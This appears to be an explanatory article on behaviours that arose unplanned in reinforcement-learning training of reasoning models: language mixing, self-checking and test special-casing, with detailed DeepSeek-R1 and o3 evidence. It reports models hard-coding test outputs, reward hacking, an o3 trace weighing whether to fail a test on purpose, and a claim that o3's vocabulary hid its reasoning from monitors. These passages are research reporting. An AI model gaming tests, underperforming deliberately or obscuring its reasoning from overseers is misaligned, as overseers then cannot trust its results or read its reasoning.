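# Unanticipated behaviours from reinforcement learning on language-model reasoning

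## What is outcome-reward training, and when is a behaviour unanticipated?

Outcome-reward training trains a language model by scoring only its final result. Researchers also call it reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A program checks whether an answer to a mathematics question matches the known one, or whether code passes its tests. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce text like the text that scored well. Since 2024, AI developers have used this method to build "reasoning models", which write out their working at length before they answer. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the method "the de facto new major stage" in building a language model.

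Four behaviours that nobody had designed appeared in such training. Some models switch between human languages partway through their working, which researchers call language mixing. Many models re-check an earlier step and sometimes revise it (self-verification), often after a word such as "wait" or "hmm". Coding models sometimes write programs that fit the particular tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs, without solving the general problem (test special-casing). Models can also fill their working with doubts, repeated checks and extra alternatives that lengthen it without improving the answer (verbose hedging).

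### From predicting text to earning rewards

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this stage, called pretraining, gives every token equal weight whatever its quality. The model therefore continues text in the manner of its training data. Given an exam question, it might produce an answer or the next exam question. From 2018 to 2023, developers made progress mainly by enlarging the pretraining stage, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Since then they have put much more effort into reinforcement learning on top of pretraining.

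A model will write intermediate steps before its answer when given a suitable prompt. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model generates the trace one token at a time, like any other text, and each token becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the model can record intermediate results in the trace and use them later.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, some procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. This doesn't require worked solutions, unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples that someone else has written.

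Developers first used reinforcement learning on language models at scale with human preference as the reward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3. They trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer, and used its score as the reward. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

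The contractors, though, were reading whole answers. If an answer had changed language halfway through or wavered for three pages, they would presumably have ranked it low, and the reward model would have learned to score such answers low. Outcome rewards remove the human reader and give developers a signal that is cheap and hard to dispute. Karpathy, in remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced, gave this as one reason for the rapid progress in coding: unit tests pass or fail, while writing "is much harder to explicitly judge".

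### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually bare version of the method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no fine-tuning on example reasoning first, a set-up that researchers call zero-RL. They suspected that human-written reasoning patterns would narrow the model's exploration. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. (The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is a separate model whose training included edited examples and further rewards.)

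Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, from ordinary web pages and e-books. The team did not deliberately add machine-written text, but some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. Much of the text concerned mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues say the base model had therefore been exposed to a significant volume of reasoning traces. The "Zero" in the trained model's name refers only to the missing fine-tuning stage.

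The team placed each question inside the same short prompt template, which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks the problem through before answering. One pair of tags marks off the reasoning and another the answer. The team deliberately left out instructions about which language to use, how long to go on or whether to check anything, because it wanted to observe what the model would do by itself.

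For each question, the model generated 16 answers, with enough randomness that they differed. Each training step covered 32 questions, so it produced 512 answers. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long until about step 8,200, when the team doubled the limit.

For mathematics, a rule gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the system ran the program against test cases. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check automatically. A format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, went to answers that put the reasoning inside its tags. The reward was therefore not purely an outcome reward, but the format part concerned only presentation. Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had found such models prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way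 the designers did not intend.

Training lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million sampled answers, and took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's use of the word "wait" also rose sharply during training, which the team called an "aha moment".

### How scores become changes to the model

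The algorithm behind the run is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method before it, PPO, required a second network of similar size to estimate how promising a half-finished answer was. GRPO drops that network and compares the answers to a question with one another. Each answer gets an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

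Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct and all 16 follow the format. The format reward adds the same amount to every answer, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. That leaves four rewards of 1 and twelve of 0, with a mean of 4/16 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58.

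These figures use a standard deviation calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by 16. Dividing by 15 instead gives +1.68 and −0.56, which changes nothing important. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related algorithm, notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation.

The same arithmetic for other groups of 16 looks like this:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
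|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

Training very strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard question. Questions that the model always or never solves contribute nothing to learning, and Wang and colleagues describe later recipes that filter them out. Dividing by the standard deviation is contentious. It inflates the advantages on questions with nearly uniform results, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but removing it also weakens the signal from those rare successes. The developers of OLMo 3, a fully open model, removed it.

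The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of each token in an answer, given the text before it, in proportion to the advantage. To prevent abrupt changes, a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from a change in probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. In R1-Zero the penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. The team also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so there was little to keep the model close to its original way of writing.

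Under outcome rewards, every token in an answer has the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a false start, a sentence in another language, an unnecessary second check and one step that solves the problem, every token in it gets +1.73. If a wrong answer has an error only in its last line, the correct steps get −0.58, just as the error does. *DeepSeekMath* also tested process supervision, in which a reward model scores each step and a token's advantage depends on the scores from that point on. R1-Zero did not use process supervision.

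Such a crude signal teaches mostly through averaging. A habit that helps turns up more often in right answers, so training strengthens it. A habit that has no effect on the result turns up in right and wrong answers alike, so over enough samples the updates for and against it roughly cancel. But 16 samples may be too few for that, and because one set of parameters produces all of the text, strengthening a useful habit can strengthen something else too. The algorithm can also bias the result, as GRPO can towards longer answers. Training can only amplify what the model already produces at least occasionally. Guo and colleagues also make this point, explaining that pretraining enabled the base model to generate plausible candidates and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

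### What the reward leaves free

In R1-Zero's training, a correct answer of 12 received the same accuracy reward whether the working was in English, Chinese or alternating sentences of both, whether it took ten lines or thirty thousand tokens, and whether its tone was confident or anxious. The reward was 1 whether the model reached 12 by a careful derivation, a systematic search or two errors that happened to cancel. With code, a program that solves the problem and one that merely fits the tests get the same score unless a test distinguishes them.

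Language, length, style and method can all affect whether the model reaches the right answer, and when they do, the reward shapes them indirectly. Otherwise, the base model's habits may persist or drift. So when a behaviour appears in training, pretraining may have supplied it, the reward may have selected it because it helped, or a quirk of the checker or the algorithm may have favoured it. These origins can also combine, which is a large part of why researchers disagree about the four behaviours.

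### Undesigned, unpredicted, unexplained

When people call a behaviour "emergent" or "surprising", they often mean one of three things. It may be undesigned, meaning nobody put it into the reward, the prompt or the examples. It may be unpredicted, meaning nobody said beforehand that it would appear. Or it may be unexplained, meaning nobody has a tested account of how it arises.

Roboticists ran into this confusion decades ago. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) used a test for emergence that requires the link between a system's design and its behaviour to be non-obvious even to an observer who knows the design completely. The paper imagines an engineer who evolves a robot to clear rubbish from office floors. The robot picks up 72% of the items, which delights the client, but the engineer has no idea how its sensors and control program achieve this. The cleaning is unexplained,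 but it is hardly undesigned, since the engineer asked for it.

Ronald and Sipper's companion paper, *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, describes a face-recognition network that scores 98.5% in the laboratory and 2.3% on its first day at city hall. Nobody designed or predicted the failure. The engineer traces it to a change in the lighting but cannot explain it in terms of neurons and connections. So a behaviour can have a good explanation at one level and none at another.

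A behaviour can also be predicted without being designed. Ronald and Sipper call something close to this "unsurprising surprise", which they compare to planning one's own surprise party. The surprise stays within bounds that the engineer expected.

"Unanticipated" here means undesigned and, to some degree, unpredicted. A convincing later explanation does not make a behaviour anticipated. Because such explanations tend to make behaviours look obvious in retrospect, only statements made before a behaviour was known count as predictions of it.

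The words "to some degree" matter because predictions vary in how specific they are. The weakest useful prediction gives only the *kind* of behaviour, for example that a model trained against tests will exploit gaps between the tests and the task. A prediction of *form* adds what the behaviour will look like, such as code containing a list of the expected outputs. A prediction of *conditions* identifies the training runs in which the behaviour will appear, by base model, reward, tasks and amount of training. Someone might predict the conditions correctly without the kind or form, if they foresee that a certain set-up will go wrong but are mistaken about how.

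Predictions of kind are worth taking seriously. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought they were usually the best that a science of complex phenomena could offer. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science*, he limited economic theory to "kinds of patterns which will appear if certain general conditions are satisfied", and held that it could seldom predict specific events. Such claims are testable if they rule something out. "Training will exploit weak tests" could turn out to be false, whereas "training will produce something odd" rules out almost nothing. Even if the claim about weak tests is true, a developer about to start a run would still want to know whether it will happen in that run.

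## Why do reasoning models switch languages in mid-thought?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single reasoning trace. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as a fault, along with the traces' generally poor readability, and DeepSeek built R1 partly to correct both. In early 2025, users of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 noticed that parts of its displayed reasoning were in Chinese when they had asked a question in English. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so these reports couldn't establish how often it happened. Models with published weights have been much more informative, because outside researchers can run them on hundreds of questions and count how often they switch languages.

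DeepSeek's only explanation was a remark that it had trained the base model on several languages, especially English and Chinese. That explains why R1-Zero could write in both, but not why a model would switch between them halfway through a problem or why switching should become more common during training.

Researchers have considered three explanations. Mixing languages may help the model reach correct answers, so that outcome rewards reinforce it, in which case preventing it should lower accuracy. The model may have inherited the habit from multilingual pretraining, in which case base models should mix languages before any reinforcement learning. Or mixing may become more common during training because nothing in the reward corrects it, in which case changes in its frequency should have little effect on accuracy.

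### The language consistency reward

To keep R1's traces in one language, DeepSeek added a further reward to the ones for accuracy and format:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

DeepSeek scored each reasoning trace by the fraction of its words that were in the target language, so a trace with a fifth of its words in another language scored 0.8. It added this score directly to the rest of the reward.

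The strength of the resulting push depends on how GRPO compares answers. Leaving the format reward aside, a correct answer with a half-Chinese trace scores 1.5 and a wrong answer in pure English scores 1, so correctness usually still matters more. Suppose, though, that all 16 answers to an easy question are correct. With the accuracy reward alone, the model would learn nothing from them. Now add the language reward, and let eight traces be entirely in English and eight be 98% English. The mean language reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the purely English traces get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. These advantages are as large as those that separate right answers from wrong ones when half the group is correct. Once the model has mastered a question, GRPO therefore turns even a small difference in language into a strong push towards consistency.

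DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had already fine-tuned on worked reasoning. As reinforcement learning went on, the model's language consistency stayed stable with the reward but gradually deteriorated without it. DeepSeek plotted the benchmark results but described the difference only in words, reporting comparable performance on mathematics and slightly worse performance on coding with the reward. The company kept the reward anyway because people prefer readable traces.

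This loss is weak evidence that mixing helps, though later researchers have often cited it as a sign that it does. The loss appeared in one small model and on one of two benchmarks, and any extra reward can draw training slightly away from accuracy, even if the behaviour it discourages wasn't useful. The run without the language reward is more informative. Mixing increased during that run while the training method stayed the same, so reinforcement learning itself must have had some part in the increase.

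### Counting the switches

The most detailed test of whether mixing helps comes from Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. They gave ten models the 500 mathematics problems of the MATH500 benchmark, in English and in Chinese, and used a rule-based program to find switches between the two languages. The program ignored formulas, function names and single letters, which look the same in a Chinese text as in an English one. These are the results for seven of the models:

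| Model | Main training after pretraining | Chinese problems with a switch | English problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human preference | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome rewards | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome rewards | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human preference | 8.4% | 0.4% |
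| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome rewards | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome rewards and language reward | 27.1% | 0.0% |

Among the Qwen models, the base model already mixes, so pretraining supplied the habit. Fine-tuning and human preference then suppress it, presumably because people write their example answers in one language and prefer to read answers in one language. The models trained with outcome rewards mix most. (DeepSeek's base model switched on 32.2% of Chinese problems, but Li and colleagues set that figure aside because the model tended to ramble and failed to stop.)

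Models have more opportunities to switch in longer traces, which could explain the jump. Li and colleagues therefore prompted the base and instruct models to reason at length. On Chinese problems, the Qwen base model averaged about 1,040 tokens and QwQ-32B-Preview about 1,580. If the base model had written traces as long as QwQ's and switched at the same rate per token, its figure would have risen from 14.8% to roughly 22%, still far below 77.4%.

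Even so, only 4.28% of the tokens in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to Chinese problems were in a language other than Chinese. Mixed traces were typically in Chinese with pieces of English, and English traces almost never contained pieces of Chinese.

Li and colleagues sorted the switches into four patterns. Most often, the model inserted a short English phrase where English is more compact or less ambiguous. "Undefined" is one token, while the two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each, and one of them can also mean "meaningless". The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity", and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer", which it seems to have imitated, possibly from fine-tuning examples. On hard problems, it sometimes switched to English completely when it was stuck, but often still failed. The first two patterns look useful, and bilingual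 people do the same.

The DeepSeek rows are harder to interpret. R1-Zero, which had no language reward, switched on 10.9% of Chinese problems, while R1, which had one, switched on 27.1%. DeepSeek had reported the reverse. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from their use of greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most probable next token. During training, DeepSeek instead sampled tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If an English word has a 10% chance of coming next in a Chinese trace and a Chinese word is more likely, random sampling will still pick the English word one time in ten, but greedy decoding never will. However, Li and colleagues used greedy decoding for R1 too, so the explanation works only if R1-Zero's switches mostly came from low-probability tokens and R1's mostly came from tokens that were the most probable choice. Running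 both models again with random sampling would test this.

A comparison of finished models also can't isolate the effect of outcome rewards, since developers usually add other training stages. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call their claim about outcome rewards preliminary. They did look inside one run, by testing successive versions of a small 1.5-billion-parameter model on English problems as GRPO training progressed:

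| Training step | Answers that mix languages | Mean score, mixed | Mean score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

For the first 800 steps, answers that mixed languages scored better than answers in one language, so GRPO would have reinforced the foreign words in them along with everything else. Li and colleagues write that mixed answers "consistently" did better, but at step 1,200 they did slightly worse, and after that there were no single-language answers left to compare. The sample may also have been small. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, as they would be with 64 answers per step, and in that case only nine answers at step 1,200 were in one language.

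A higher score for mixed-language answers doesn't mean that the mixing raised the score. The model might have mixed languages more on the attempts where it also reasoned more thoroughly. To test whether mixing helps, researchers have to change how much the model mixes languages and measure the effect on its score.

### Preventing and forcing a switch

Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from choosing English tokens while it answered Chinese problems, so it had to continue in Chinese. Its accuracy on the Chinese MATH500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points from 90.6%, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.0017).

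Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, and got the opposite result. The model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. They think it reasons better about Gaokao-style questions in Chinese because such questions appear mostly in Chinese in the pretraining data, but that it still switches to English because switching usually works.

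Blocking tokens can force a model into wording it would never otherwise use, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may reduce accuracy by itself. On the Gaokao questions, any such loss was evidently smaller than the benefit of staying in Chinese, but this result doesn't show how much of the 5.6-point drop on MATH500 was caused by the blocking itself.

In a finer version of the experiment, Li and colleagues changed one switch at a time. At a chosen point in a trace, they either blocked a switch that the model was about to make or forced one that it wasn't, then let it finish and compared the final answers with and without the switch. They labelled 2,670 points on the Gaokao questions. In 382 cases, switching produced a correct answer where staying in one language did not, and in 268 cases it did the reverse. In the remaining 2,020, about three-quarters, switching made no difference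 to whether the answer was right.

Li and colleagues then trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help, and used its predictions to block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions, though the results varied considerably between random splits of the data (standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12). They conclude that mixing is "a deliberate strategy", but their data support the weaker claim that some switches help. About three-quarters of the switches they labelled on the Gaokao questions had no effect, and a small add-on network could improve on the model's own choices.

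### Hard problems and strong languages

If a model falls back on the language it reasons in best, mixing should be most common when the prompt is in another language and the problem is hard. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern across 15 languages in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*. They labelled each line of a trace by language and measured mixing by the entropy of these labels, which is zero when every line is in the same language and rises as the lines divide more evenly among several.

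One test used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Language mixing mostly increased as the puzzles were made harder by raising the number of characters from two to eight. School and university subjects showed the same pattern. In a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, language-mixing entropy averaged 0.11 for elementary mathematics, 0.32 for high-school mathematics and 0.39 for college mathematics. Mixing was also more common in science and mathematics than in the humanities, although the models' accuracy didn't suggest that the science questions were harder overall.

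When the prompt was in English or Chinese, the models mostly reasoned in that language. When the prompt was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese, they often mixed in English or Chinese, then tended to return to the prompt's language for the final answer. Wang and colleagues find this unsurprising because developers train these models on the final answer and leave the reasoning unconstrained.

One experiment restricted the writing system that a model could use while reasoning. On logic puzzles, Hindi prompts produced 44% to 115% more correct answers when the model had to reason in the Latin alphabet. For Arabic and Japanese prompts, accuracy was also much higher with Latin or Chinese characters than with the prompt's own script. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing just one of them, so the improvement came from reasoning in a language that the model handles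 well, not from switching between two. For Chinese prompts, accuracy was about the same whether the model was restricted to Chinese characters or left free.

That last result seems to conflict with the 5.6-point loss that Li and colleagues found, but they tested different models and used mathematics problems instead of logic puzzles. English technical terms may be useful more often in mathematics problems. *Logic-RL* (Xie and colleagues, 2025), which also used logic puzzles, found that answers without mixing were more accurate, but Li and colleagues discount that finding because it rests on a single dataset. So the benefit of mixing seems to depend on the task, and the best evidence for that benefit comes from one model.

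Some evidence about the mechanism comes from the logit lens, a method that converts the activity in a model's intermediate layers into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. With Hindi prompts, Wang and colleagues found mostly Latin-script words in the intermediate layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, and Hindi script only in the last few layers. As the puzzles became harder, Latin script increased both inside the model and in the written trace. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1, although each rests on only seven levels of difficulty. One interpretation is that the model processes much of the problem in an English-like form whatever the prompt's language, and switches languages when it fails to convert the result back into that language.

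Models can also pick up language mixing from other models. Three models in the study learned to reason by imitating R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning of their own, and all three mixed languages more than the models they started from. In the largest, average entropy rose from 0.07 to 0.23.

### Which explanation fits?

Models clearly pick up the habit in pretraining, since the Qwen base model switched languages on one Chinese problem in seven. But mixing increased in both training runs that researchers followed step by step, which pretraining alone would not explain.

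Deciding between selection and drift is harder. Some switches lead to correct answers, and GRPO will reinforce them. But it also reinforces harmless switches in the same answers, and these accidental boosts may not cancel out, so a few useful switches could raise the rate of useless ones. This would explain why mixing can rise to 100% of answers in a run even though about three-quarters of individual switches, at least on the Gaokao questions, have no effect.

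Repeating the same training run from several random starting points would help to distinguish selection from drift. Mixing should increase in every run if selection dominates, but increase in some and fall in others if drift dominates. Until someone does this, the most reasonable reading is that models learn to mix languages in pretraining, outcome rewards favour some of that mixing, and much of the rest survives because nothing penalises it. The language reward works by penalising mixing, but Wang and colleagues still found some in R1.

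### Strange English in o3

A trace can also become hard to read while staying in English. The best-known example is OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, whose traces contain words such as "overshadow", "vantage", "marinade" and "disclaim" where they have no obvious meaning. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming* (2025), Bronson Schoen of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and colleagues found that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as in ordinary web text. These words were rare at the start of o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities and became common as training continued. A follow-up check found the same for "autop", a term of uncertain origin that o3 used in phrases such as "autop-run", apparently to mean a test harness.

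Other words changed their meaning. Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI's alignment blog in March 2026, compared versions of o3 from different points in its capabilities training, before any safety training. Early versions rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later versions used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading the model. o3 also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research group, for almost anything connected with safety or evaluation. In the five tests the researchers examined, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

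Words like these are easier to overlook than "marinade". A sentence about "watchers" looks like ordinary English, so a reader may not realise that the word has taken on a special meaning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find such terms, whereas "overshadow" can be found immediately with a simple frequency count.

The most notorious feature of o3's traces is the repetition of strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", sometimes for many lines. Versions of o3 from before safety training do this much less, although people had taken the repetition as a sign of what outcome rewards do to language. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes it as relatively infrequent at that stage and tentatively attributes the additional illegibility to alignment training. OpenAI's alignment method for o3 included fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so it acted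 directly on how the model wrote. Schoen, who had originally blamed capabilities training for all the illegibility, was surprised by the finding and changed his mind about the repetition.

The odd vocabulary appeared before safety training. In a trace from that stage, quoted in the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, o3 writes "overshadow parted illusions" in the middle of an otherwise understandable argument about whether to fail a test on purpose. So capabilities training seems to have produced the vocabulary, and later training seems to have made the model repeat it. This before-and-after comparison of a single model doesn't establish that fine-tuning on traces generally has this effect.

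*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* gives a more sinister explanation, in which o3's language formed under adversarial pressure and served to hide its reasoning from "the watchers". One reader of the post objected that hard-to-read traces can still be useful for detecting misbehaviour. In tests of this, o3 did about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini and the Chinese model Kimi K2, and better than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes far more readable traces. So if o3's language did develop to hide its reasoning, it hid it poorly.

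### Does outcome reward cause drift by default?

In 2026 Schoen argued with two pseudonymous writers, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn, over whether o3 is typical. The question mattered because developers read traces to check for misbehaviour, and some people had forecast that models would eventually stop reasoning in readable English altogether.

Schoen argues that outcome rewards cause words to drift in meaning unless the developer acts to prevent it. The reward doesn't require the trace to follow ordinary usage, so private habits accumulate, much as a person's hurried notes become unreadable to anyone else. He doesn't claim that models invent a whole new language or that the repetition is inevitable. If a heavily trained model reasons in clean, friendly English, he thinks people should suspect that its developer has trained the trace directly.

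Nostalgebraist considers o3 the outlier. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other families write traces much closer to normal English, and some of those models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, the need for accuracy does little to shape the style of the trace at current levels of ability. Style depends on the starting model and on messy details of the training, so a model that begins reinforcement learning with readable reasoning will tend to keep it.

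1a3orn puts more weight on mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data that often includes worked reasoning. He thinks o3's repetitions come from poor training and that a better set-up would remove them. He also examined an apparent case of a model inventing shorthand. When DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on puzzles about the order of events named after animals, its traces became clipped and it shortened the animals' names. The shorthand didn't save tokens. "Dog" is one token but "Dg" is two, and one abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full. Although DeepSeek had penalised long traces, the shorthand is therefore very unlikely to have arisen as a way to save tokens, and it looks much more like an imitation of human notes.

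The occasional Chinese in that model's traces supports the same conclusion. In one example, the model wrote a phrase meaning "also don't know" but replaced the last character with a wrong one that is pronounced the same. People who type Chinese by its sound often make this mistake. A language model doesn't type by sound, so it presumably learned the error from human text.

This is good evidence against the idea of a new, efficient language. It is weaker evidence against Schoen's claim that ordinary words acquire new meanings, as "watchers" did. The evidence also comes from a model whose developer applied both a length penalty and a language reward.

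### A legibility study and a faulty host

For a while, the strongest evidence from outside OpenAI was Arun Jose's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Jose gave several models difficult science questions with the multiple-choice options removed, and had GPT-4o rate how illegible their traces were. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.30 and R1-Zero averaged 4.59. R1 scored above 7 on 29.4% of its traces, some of which were complete gibberish.

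nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and hadn't seen anything like this. R1's weights are public, so many companies run copies of it, and Jose had reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such companies. A badly configured copy can lapse into strings of unrelated words. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again on the same 100 questions, three times each, and changed only the hosting company. The average fell to about 2.3 and no trace scored above 5.

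The new host's copy also made fewer errors, answering 28.8% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 40.3% for the original host's copy. On the questions where Jose's traces had been least legible, the error rate fell from 78% to 48%. Both companies apparently used the same reduced numerical precision, so that can't explain the difference. DeepSeek itself no longer offers R1, so neither copy can be compared with an official one, but the more accurate copy seems unlikely to be the faulty one.

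Jose found this convincing. He agreed that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper didn't support some of its claims. He added that the grader may have given high scores to traces that were merely hard to follow. He still thought illegible reasoning might help a model somewhat, even if less than legible reasoning would.

The re-run covered R1 but not R1-Zero. R1-Zero is the more relevant model because DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write readable traces. The same problem may affect the language-mixing figures, since Li and colleagues also reached DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter. Running both models through a second host would be an easy way to check their odd finding that R1 mixed languages more than R1-Zero.

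### Evidence from newer models

Without Jose's result for R1, Schoen can still cite o3, DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero, and Meta's report on its Code World Model. Meta found that gibberish usually lowers reward and declines early in training, but can increase later if a few gibberish attempts happen to succeed, especially on long software tasks. The same accidental reinforcement could also spread useless language switches.

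Language mixing has also reappeared in OpenAI's models. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, Apollo Research reported that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. This is about 34 times GPT-5's rate. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into loops. Schoen takes this as a sign that anyone who explains away strange traces as a laboratory's mistake will soon need another such explanation for new ones. nostalgebraist replies that OpenAI's models have peculiar verbal habits in their answers as well as their reasoning, so this one fits his view equally well.

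nostalgebraist also asked Schoen what observation would count against the claim that reasoning traces drift into unreadability by default. If an unreadable trace supports the claim, and a readable one only means that the developer must have intervened, then no model's traces could ever refute it. That is a fair complaint, but the problem lies partly in what developers disclose. nostalgebraist's best example was Anthropic's Claude, whose recent versions stayed readable even though Anthropic had said that it no longer trained the traces directly. It later emerged that some of this training had continued by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, the programs that assigned rewards had access to the reasoning traces. It adds that Anthropic had made the same mistake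 with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Even a run without such a mistake may not be a clean test, because developers often begin training a new model on traces from an older one. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that the new model could then inherit some of the older one's reasoning habits. If it inherited a readable style, nostalgebraist would call that a good starting point, and Schoen would call it the delayed effect of training on traces.

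An experiment could distinguish between the two views, which observing finished models can't do. A developer would fine-tune some copies of a base model on readable traces but not others, train all of them with the same rewards based only on outcomes, not the trace, and track how they use particular words. Schoen would expect meanings to drift in both groups, while nostalgebraist would expect the fine-tuned copies to stay readable.

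## Did reinforcement learning teach models to check their own work?

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning taught models to check their own work is one worked equation in *DeepSeek-R1*. An intermediate version of R1-Zero was asked to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squared both sides twice and arrived at x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. A little later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", wrote that it would re-evaluate its work step by step, and started again by squaring both sides. DeepSeek's researchers called this an aha moment for them too.

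This problem is worth re-checking because squaring an equation can add false solutions. The four solutions of the longer equation sum to zero, since it has no x³ term, but only one of them, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, solves the original. A model that added up all four would get the wrong answer. However, every step DeepSeek published before the interruption is correct, and the excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, so the example shows the model stopping to reconsider but doesn't show that it found a mistake.

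People have taken the aha moment as evidence that the model began writing words like "wait", that it began to re-check its work, and that re-checking made it more accurate. These are separate claims. A model can write "wait" and continue without re-checking, re-check without using any such word, or re-check constantly without ever finding a mistake. Even if all three claims are true, the base model may have had the habit before reinforcement learning.

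### When did "wait" appear?

DeepSeek counted ten reflective words during the run. Three experts chose the words, which included "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", as well as "but" and "however". Their combined count rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. "Wait", by contrast, was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

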